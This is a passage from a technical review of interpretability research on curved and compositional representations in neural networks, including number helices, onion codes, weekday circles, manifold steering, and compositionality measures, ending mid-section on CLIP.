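B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The encoding of a number combines a line with four circles, each with a different period. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. The numbers 37 and 87 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, because they have the same last digit, and at opposite points on the circle with period 100.

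To test the model, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with one number changed and replaced the activation for the wrong number with the helix's prediction for the right one. They then measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, and compared the helix with other ways of approximating the activation:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
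|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. For division and multiplication, the unshuffled helix did worse than the principal components, so the activations must contain something else that these tasks use.

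Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers could not identify how the MLPs combine the angles, but they suspect the MLPs use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which requires multiplying parts of one helix by parts of the other.

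The irreducibility test does not clearly settle whether the helix is one feature. For numbers below 100, being even or odd is independent of the remainder when divided by 5, so the parts with periods 2 and 5 would be separable if they were alone. But the linear part determines both, so the three parts are not independent. Lee and colleagues list a related case, a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

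### Onion codes

Circles and helices each lie in a fixed subspace. Recurrent networks provide a clear example of a code that does not. A recurrent network, an older design, reads a sequence one token at a time and must store whatever it will use later in a single activation, its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

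The small networks stored a token's place in the sequence as a magnitude. In a simplified version that Csordás and colleagues built, the first token's vector enters the state at full length, the second at 0.4 of its length, the third at 0.16, and so on. With only two possible tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

To read it back, the network finds the largest component, which is A, outputs it and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.16, 0.4), in which B is largest. Subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (0.16, 0), which is A again. The method always works because the later tokens add up to less than the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

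A linear probe can easily read the first token, because the first coordinate is at least 1 for A and less than 1 for B. The third token is hard to read this way, because the first coordinate is 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56 when that token is A, and 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4 when it is B. The values for A and B alternate, so no threshold separates them, and the second coordinate doesn't help because it is always 1.56 minus the first.

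Csordás and colleagues compared three hypotheses about the trained networks. The network might have a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, or an onion code. For each hypothesis they learned an intervention that swaps tokens inside the state, and checked how often the network then repeated the altered sequence exactly:

| Intervention (accuracy, %) | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
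|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion code | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion intervention subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position. When the researchers removed its learned dependence on position, accuracy fell to 21%. The intervention also works on large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone wouldn't prove that a network relies on magnitude. The failure of both linear interventions on the two smallest network sizes is stronger evidence. A weak search method alone doesn't explain that failure, because the intervention on pairs was 95% accurate in 64-dimensional networks that were trained without receiving their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel off one token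 at a time.

Replacing the linear probe with an MLP does not solve the problem either. On the original 64-dimensional networks, the linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time and the MLP 4%, while a probe that extracted one token at a time reached 97%.

The small networks probably learned this code because it uses fewer directions. Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But the network can't reach a token in the middle without first removing the ones before it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, but did not test this. Transformers need them less in this task, since attention gives them direct access to each earlier token.

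### Are circles non-linear?

The first version of Engels and colleagues' paper had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, replied that the usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis, which Olah had helped to write, mixed up two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

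- Composition as addition: the representation of several features together is the sum of their separate representations.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature's vector longer makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning.

Olah considers the second claim, that features add and scale, much more important. Most existing methods need little change if features have several dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a network's weights.

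A circle can have both properties. Each of its points lies on a ray from the centre, and moving outwards along Tuesday's ray represents Tuesday more strongly. This fits the cone that Engels and colleagues found. Probing for Tuesday still means finding a single direction, so earlier successes with probes and steering remain evidence for linearity in Olah's sense. Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction, and now call their features linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

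In an onion code, the state is a sum of token vectors, but the size of a vector encodes the token's position instead of how strongly the token is represented, so shrinking the vector moves the token to a later position. This makes the code a counterexample even to Olah's broader version of the strong hypothesis, though researchers have so far found it only in small recurrent networks trained on a simple task.

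The remaining disagreement about circles is over what to count as the feature. Olah notes that we can probably describe any multi-dimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but suggests that continuity would favour treating it as a single feature. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle represents something that seven separate day features would miss.

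### Presence and value

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain how a circle could arise with either presence-coding or value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, which a linear probe can read.

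Features that represent whether something is present can form a circle just because of which words occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder like Elhage and colleagues' toy network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the twelve month vectors formed a circle in calendar order, though the task involved no calculation with dates. Interference can be useful in this network because related words help to reconstruct each other. For example, "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas", which often appears in the same passage. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the month vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

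The shape of value-coding features depends on the task. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, and chose the training pairs so that no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and linear probes fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept the two coordinate directions and averaged out everything else. Removing only these two directions reduced it to 22%, roughly what guessing among four quadrants would give.

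A circle of seven weekdays can fit both definitions. A classifier can detect each day, and a linear probe can recover the cosine and sine of each day's angle. To decide between the two, we need to know why the circle is there and whether positions between the days mean anything.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle of weekdays also encodes time of day. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the effect was small and probably did not encode time. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Nearly all the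 variation between clock times (99.8%) was outside the plane of the circle.

An intervention led to the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far along a direction that separated "late" from "early" and lay outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

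They also tested whether points between two days encode uncertainty about which day is meant. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it towards the other day. In Olah's terms, this is a change of intensity along one day's ray.

These results favour reading the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B as seven presence-coding features in calendar order. The number helix is a better candidate for value coding, because it also fit numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out when fitting it. Weekdays are also an unusually hard test of continuity because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a continuous concept such as colour.

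## Whether curved arrangements of a concept guide behaviour

The days of the week can form a circle in a plot of a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that arrangement. GPT-2 has such a circle but can't do arithmetic with days. To test whether a curve affects behaviour, researchers move activations along it and compare the outputs with those from other paths between the same points.

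### Manifolds as terms in a sum

A concept manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations in which position encodes the value of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plots several from Llama 3.1 8B, including curves for ages and temperatures and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. Hue varies around the bowl.

They extend the linear representation hypothesis to such sets. In their additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

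x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

with one term for each of the few concepts active in the input. Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ places that manifold in activation space. For a sentence about the temperature of a lake on Tuesday, the sum might include one point from the weekday circle and one from the temperature curve. If a manifold is a ray, meaning a half-line that starts at the origin, its term is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues had already allowed each feature a subspace of its own. A manifold also specifies which points in that subspace occur.

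Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy this model. They say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, because a mathematical manifold is smooth everywhere and real activations may not be. For weekdays, researchers have seven average activations, one for each day, and choose the curve that joins them. They also choose the prompts. Bhalla and colleagues filled templates with different values of one concept, so the largest differences between the activations mostly reflect that concept. The same curve may be much harder to see in activations from ordinary text.

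### How training data produce curves

Some curves follow directly from which words occur together. Suppose a table records how strongly the names of the seasons go together in text, with 2 for a season and itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. A word embedding model looks for vectors whose products reproduce such a table, and these four do so exactly:

winter (1, 0, 1), spring (0, 1, 1), summer (−1, 0, 1), autumn (0, −1, 1)

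The third coordinate is the same for all four seasons. The first two arrange them around a circle in calendar order, although the model has only matched a table of numbers.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how much more often two words occur together than by chance depends only on the distance between them, such as the number of months from one to the other. They prove that if the concept wraps around, as months do, the words' coordinates along each principal component are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves makes a circle, and faster, weaker waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

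When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the months still formed a circle, provided the embedding had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and the statistics of those words still connect the months. Prieto and colleagues found the circle without training a network, by computing principal components from a record of which months each passage mentions. Finding a circle of months in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it.

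### Steering around a curve

Steering offers a test, because a straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. On a unit circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the line between them is at a distance of

cos(154.3° / 2) = 0.22

from the centre, far from the activations for any of the seven days. The angle also changes unevenly along this line. For the first 36% of the way it is closest to Monday's, and for the last 36% it is closest to Thursday's. Tuesday and Wednesday share the short stretch in between, where the readings for both are only about 0.2, compared with 1 on the circle. We would therefore expect straight-line steering to jump from Monday to Thursday, while steering around the circle should pass through the days between.

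Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether curved arrangements guide behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and others about months, letters and ages. They took activations from a late layer, at the last token before the answer, and reduced them to their first 64 principal components. Then they averaged the activations that shared a correct answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages.

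They fitted another curve to the outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the output distributions also form a loop. Before fitting, they took the square root of each probability. Straight-line distance between the resulting points is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

If the two curves have the same geometry, distances along one should be proportional to distances along the other. The correlation between these distances was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the activations instead, the correlations with distances along the output curve fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

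They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability moved through the neighbouring values in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any single value of the concept. To measure how unnatural an output distribution p was, they compared it with the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using

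−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This distance is 0 if p and q are identical, and 0.35 if q assigns all probability to Monday and p divides it equally between Monday and Thursday. They added up these distances along each path.

To test the reverse direction, from outputs to activations, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce them. They then used R² to measure how closely the path they found followed the activation curve.

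| Task | Correlation with output distances (curve / straight) | Total distance from natural outputs (curve / straight) | R² with the activation curve (search result / straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

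The fitted curve passes exactly through the average activation for each day, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday is almost certain to produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. Steering along straight lines from each day's average to the next would probably do so too. The steering results therefore support following the order of the days, but they don't show that the model uses the points on the curve between the averages.

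Besides following different paths, the two kinds of steering changed different amounts of the activation. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference may explain some of the gap in naturalness.

The reverse test has neither problem, because the search could leave the curve, and the straight line used for comparison lay in the same 64 dimensions. For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on changes in the activation's length, which may itself have discouraged paths through the middle. The search for weekdays had no such penalty, and the path still bent towards the curve. The reverse test is therefore the study's best evidence that the outputs depend on the curve's shape.

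In all four tasks, the possible answers are the concept's values, and the researchers knew their order beforehand. The activations also come from near the end of the computation, where we would expect them to resemble the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which appear less directly in outputs, have a geometry that one could fit this way.

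In a further experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions across the grid in one direction with little change in the other. Training statistics for the nouns can't explain the sheet, so a model must also be able to build such geometry from its prompt.

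They also studied a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve correlated at 0.99, against 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the outputs, which were probabilities, from the distances between activations, so the method partly guaranteed a close match. The decoded images are more convincing. Halfway along the straight line, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

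### Curves for beliefs about numbers

A straight path can also change something the researcher wanted to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation with a fixed mean gave another curve.

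A set of linear probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, so no single direction worked along the whole curve. The directions changed smoothly with the mean, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. They treat this family of probes as a linear field probe, an idea from *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, in which Yocum, Allen and colleagues extend linear probing to whole spaces of values.

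The usual way to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 is to add half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This moved the mean as intended but made the distribution much wider. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Steering with the family of probes did too, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The wide distributions are unnatural only compared with the model's outputs on lists that have a stable mean. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model can therefore produce wide distributions without any intervention when the mean of its input is uncertain. Whether an output counts as natural depends on the prompts used to fit the curve.

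The experiment also tested the additive picture. If mean and spread were separate terms in a sum, the activation for any combination would follow from the two curves:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ)

where u and v are the changes along each curve from a shared starting point. The predicted activations did not match the real ones. This doesn't refute the additive mixture of manifolds, because mean and spread could be two coordinates on one curved sheet, which would then be a single term. It does show that researchers can't assume that two quantities they can vary separately have separate terms. The study covers only lists of numbers, where the correct distribution is known.

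### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, uses a curved representation to determine where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit.

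When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction. A learned dictionary described the same data with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with two or three active at a time. Adding up these features reproduced the curve with slight kinks.

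Interventions confirmed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing it damaged predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The replacement is another point on the curve and another combination of the ten features, so both descriptions predict this result.

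The curve helps explain how the count is compared with the line width. An attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, reads from earlier positions based on the product of a vector from the current position and one from each earlier position. Here, the current position holds the count c and the previous line break holds the line width k. If both were lengths along a single direction, their product would be proportional to c × k, which grows steadily with c and doesn't peak when the line is nearly full.

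Now suppose both quantities lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. Their product is cos(2(k − c)°), which is largest when they are equal. If the head first rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the product is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves with such an offset. Distinguishing 5 remaining characters from 17 required several heads with different offsets.

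The same simplified model helps explain the extra dimensions. On the slow circle, an error of five characters lowers the product only from 1 to 0.98. On a circle turning eight times as fast, the same error lowers it to 0.17, so combining the two gives a much sharper peak. Because the fast circle repeats every 22.5 characters, the combined product partially rises again at that distance. Gurnee and colleagues observed similar secondary rises and showed that they follow from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

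The researchers found the mechanism through the discrete features, after making little progress with probes and interventions alone. The curve then gave a shorter description of the mechanism, because one rotation replaces many interactions between features. But researchers can use that description only when they know which quantity varies along the curve. The model needs little curvature for the last step, because it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

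### Comparing numbers along a line

A model can also represent a concept along a curve but use only a linear part of that structure. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but shifting them along one direction was enough to change the answer.

One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model represents the pair as

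x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ turn each number into a strength. In the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, a straight line separates pairs with a larger y₁ from pairs with a larger y₂. But the model takes two steps: six neurons in one layer respond to limited ranges of the numbers, and six in the next combine these local comparisons into an answer for the whole range.

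The difference from line breaking makes sense given the tasks. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs only the sign of their difference, which a straight boundary can provide. An attention head that detects a particular difference needs a dot product that peaks at that difference, which one dimension can't produce. The shape of a representation therefore doesn't determine which part of it a computation will use.

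Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to concepts with a simple order, which excludes weekdays. Their interventions show that the directions are enough to change the answer, but the model may also have other ways to compare numbers. They found some of the directions with a search method that can exploit shortcuts, though the neurons and the attention head support the result independently.

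### The tangent-space test

These studies all start from a concept with a known structure, but *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no concept labels. The tangent space at a point on a manifold contains the directions that run along the manifold at that point. On a ray from the origin, the only such direction is the ray's own, so every point on the ray is a multiple of its tangent direction and lies in its own tangent space.

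A point on a circle does not. At (cos θ, sin θ), the tangent direction is (−sin θ, cos θ), and the product of the two is

−cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0

The point is therefore perpendicular to its tangent space. For example, adding a ray of strength 3 to Tuesday's point on a weekday circle gives the activation (3, 0.62, 0.78). Its tangent directions are (1, 0, 0) along the ray and (0, −0.78, 0.62) around the circle. Projecting the activation onto them gives the linear part, (3, 0, 0), and leaves the circular part, (0, 0.62, 0.78). For other curves, some curved content can end up in the linear part, so Mackey and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

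They checked it on a small network they had trained on two tasks. The network added numbers modulo 53 using circles, and it reconstructed a list of eight numbers that it stored linearly. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reconstruction but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged the reconstruction. The network had enough dimensions to keep everything separate, so this was an easier case than a language model with superposition.

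For language models, they estimated tangent spaces from how small changes to the input would move the activation. They then applied the J-lens, which turns an activation into scores for words, separately to the tangent part of the activation and to the remainder, and recorded how highly it ranked the expected words. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part outperformed the full activation on five of six test sets and matched it on the sixth, poetry. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, it did better on tests of multiple languages, spelling mistakes and associations, and again matched the full activation on poetry. Arithmetic was the main exception, as the remainder did better than the full activation in OLMo, and both parts did worse than the whole in Llama. Results on questions that required several factual steps varied between models.

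Linear components carried most of the content the J-lens could read. But the J-lens multiplies every activation by the same matrices, so it may be worse at reading content stored on a curve. For the language models, the test also measured what researchers can read from each part, which may differ from what the models use.

"Linear" also covers more here than single directions. If the strength of a concept can vary, its circle becomes a cone, as Engels and colleagues found for weekdays. Each point then lies in its own tangent space, because one can move outwards from the centre as well as around it, so the whole cone counts as linear under the test. It is also linear in Olah's sense. A large tangent part therefore doesn't rule out a circle of weekdays whose strength varies.

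## What makes a representation compositional

A representation is compositional if the representation of a whole is a simple function of the representations of its parts. The additive mixture of manifolds is compositional because it is a sum with one term for each concept. Compositionality matters because nobody can train a network on every combination of concepts. If a network represents a purple giraffe by combining its representations of purple and of giraffes, it may classify one correctly even if none appeared in its training data. A researcher who understands the representations of the parts can also predict the representation of the whole.

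### Rebuilding a whole from its parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this definition into a measurement. Suppose we know the parts x_a and x_b of each input x, such as "blue" and "triangle" for a blue triangle. A network f is compositional if

f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)

for every input, where * is a rule for combining two representations. Few trained networks will satisfy this exactly, and we don't know in advance which vectors stand for "blue" and "triangle". Andreas therefore searches for the part vectors that reproduce the network's representations most closely. The average mismatch that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

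TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

Here dᵢ describes how input i divides into parts, which may have parts of their own. The vector f̂(dᵢ) comes from combining the best part vectors in that arrangement, and δ measures distance.

For example, suppose the rule is addition and a network places a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0) and a red triangle at (0, 2). If the blue triangle is at (2, 2), the error is zero, because we can use (0, 0) for both "red" and "square", (2, 0) for "blue" and (0, 2) for "triangle". If the blue triangle is at (3, 3), no choice of part vectors fits all four points, and the best choice misses them by 0.35 on average.

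The result depends on fixing the rule in advance. If every input has its own description, a look-up table also counts as a rule, since it can simply list (3, 3) as the result of combining "blue" and "triangle". Andreas points out that with such a rule any representation has an error of zero, even a random one. (The same problem arises when researchers put no limits on an alignment map, the function that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed explanation.)

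A low error can also mean that the representation contains very little. A network that gave every input the same vector would have zero error. Andreas tracked the error while a small network learned visual concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background". The error started low because the network hardly distinguished its inputs at first, then rose, and then fell again.

### Counting the length of the rule

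Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose a definition that deals with both problems. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. To produce a table Z of activations, the program first lists a "sentence" for each activation, a string of symbols that names its parts. It then applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors, and corrects any remaining errors. The compositionality of Z is

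C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W), with K(Z | W) = K(f) + K(Z | W, f)

where W is the set of sentences. The numerator is the length of the whole program, and the denominator is the length of the rule and the corrections. A look-up table is still allowed as a rule, but its length now counts against it. Nobody chooses the sentences or the rule: they are whichever ones make the whole program shortest.

Suppose a network sees 10,000 objects, each with one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and that writing down one vector takes 1,000 bits. Naming one of 100 kinds of object takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If we ignore the few bits needed for the rest of the program, three possible representations compare as follows:

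| Representation | Sentences (bits) | Rule (bits) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour vector plus a shape vector | 66,400 | 20,000 | 4.3 |
| A separate, unrelated vector for each kind | 66,400 | 100,000 | 1.7 |
| The same vector for every object | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The sum scores best because its rule needs only 20 vectors. The constant representation, which had a perfect tree reconstruction error, now has the lowest possible score. The ratio also depends on the number of objects, so it is only useful for comparing representations of the same data. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so researchers have to estimate it with compression methods.

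Two years later, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, criticised definitions in which researchers supply the parts or the rule from outside. Their new measure also uses description length, but it does not directly penalise a long rule. Instead, it asks how much structure appears only when the parts are together:

K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

Here m_a and m_b are the best short models of the patterns in two parts, and m_x is the best model of the whole. Suppose two pieces of software each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function doesn't shorten either piece alone, but it shortens the two together, so m_x contains a function that is in neither m_a nor m_b.

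By this measure, placing two unrelated programs side by side creates almost no compositional structure, although the result would be perfectly compositional by Andreas's measure because a very simple rule builds the whole from its parts. The 2026 measure therefore captures a different property, and Elmoznino and colleagues tested it on strings and images rather than on a network's activations. We need the older sense of compositionality, in which a simple rule rebuilds the whole, to find out whether we can read a network's representation part by part.

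### An argument that generalisation requires sums

The simplest such rule is addition. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that a network must use addition to generalise reliably to new combinations. If they are right, the linear representation hypothesis holds partly because networks generalise well.

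Their main example is CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same space. To check whether an image contains a cat, one multiplies the image's vector by the vector for "a photo of a cat", so the caption acts as a linear probe. Uselis and colleagues describe each image by a list of k concepts, such as colour and shape, and keep the image encoder fixed. They then ask what its vectors must look like if probes trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. The argument has these premises:

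- Linear readout: a linear probe reads each concept from the vector.
- Training: gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss fits the probes. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, this method approaches the one with the widest margin.
- Divisibility: for every combination of concepts, some region of the space gives the right answer on all of them.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
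- Stability: the probes give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on.

For concepts with two values each, Uselis and colleagues prove the result for two kinds of permitted set. One kind is any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other contains one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. The vector for a combination c must then be

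z(c) = u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k)

with one part for each concept. Changing one concept must also move the vector at right angles to a change in any other concept.

With two concepts, the four vectors form a rectangle. Take colour (red or blue) and shape (square or triangle). Both kinds of permitted set now consist of any three of the four combinations, and the proof goes as follows:

1. Leave out the blue triangle. The colour probe has to separate the blue square from the two red points. We can scale the probe so that the closest points on either side of the boundary score +1 and −1. The blue square is the only blue point, so it must score +1.
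2. Leave out the blue square instead, and the blue triangle scores +1 for the same reason. Stability requires the probe to be the same in both cases, so both blue points score +1 on it. By the same argument, both red points score −1. Changing the shape therefore leaves the colour score alone, which means that the colour probe's direction w is perpendicular to the change in shape.
3. With the widest margin, the shortest line from the blue square to the segment between the two red points runs along w. Suppose it meets that segment a fraction λ of the way from the red square to the red triangle. When the red square is the lone red point, its shortest line to the blue segment meets it a fraction γ of the way from the blue square to the blue triangle. The two lines have equal length and opposite directions, so they must change the shape score by opposite amounts. These amounts are 2λ and 2γ. Neither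 fraction can be negative, so both are zero.
4. The red point closest to the blue square is therefore the red square. The same argument applies to the triangles, so going from red to blue adds the same vector for both shapes. Opposite sides are equal, and by step 2 adjacent sides are perpendicular.

With three concepts, the eight vectors form the corners of a box. Conversely, if the vectors have this form, probes trained on any permitted set will classify all the combinations correctly and stably.

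### How much depends on the premises

Exact stability is a very strong requirement. Move the two triangles half a unit to the right, so that the rectangle leans:

red square (0, 0), blue square (2, 0), red triangle (0.5, 2), blue triangle (2.5, 2)

Widest-margin probes trained on any three of these points classify the fourth correctly, for both colour and shape. But the colour boundary tilts by 14 degrees depending on which point we leave out. The example therefore satisfies transferability but not stability, which shows that correct generalisation alone doesn't guarantee right angles. It doesn't guarantee that the points are sums of parts either, because we could move one corner slightly without causing any mistakes. Uselis and colleagues give examples of sets of vectors that linear probes classify perfectly even though sums of parts explain as little as 32% of their variation. They call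 stability an idealisation, but consider some approximate form of it necessary for robust generalisation, since without it points can be arbitrarily close to a boundary.

The result depends even more on the linear readout. Uselis and colleagues require linear probes to rule out memorisation, but many modest non-linear readouts, such as a single MLP layer, fall between a linear probe and one that memorises everything. The theorem doesn't rule out a non-linear code that such a layer could read equally well for all combinations. If a network has a non-linear readout, the theorem applies only to the activation just before the readout's final linear step. It is therefore much better suited to CLIP's output vectors than to the middle layers of a language model.

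The retraining in the argument is also hypothetical. In practice, engineers train the encoder once on one dataset, and CLIP's captions provide its probes without retraining. The theorem describes what an encoder would need to pass a demanding test, but does not establish whether ordinary training produces such an encoder.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

To find out how close real models come, Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. One of their datasets, dSprites, has 180,000 images of simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and position. They estimated the part for each value, such as "red", by averaging the vectors of all images that share that value. They then tried to rebuild all 180,000 vectors from the resulting 49 parts.

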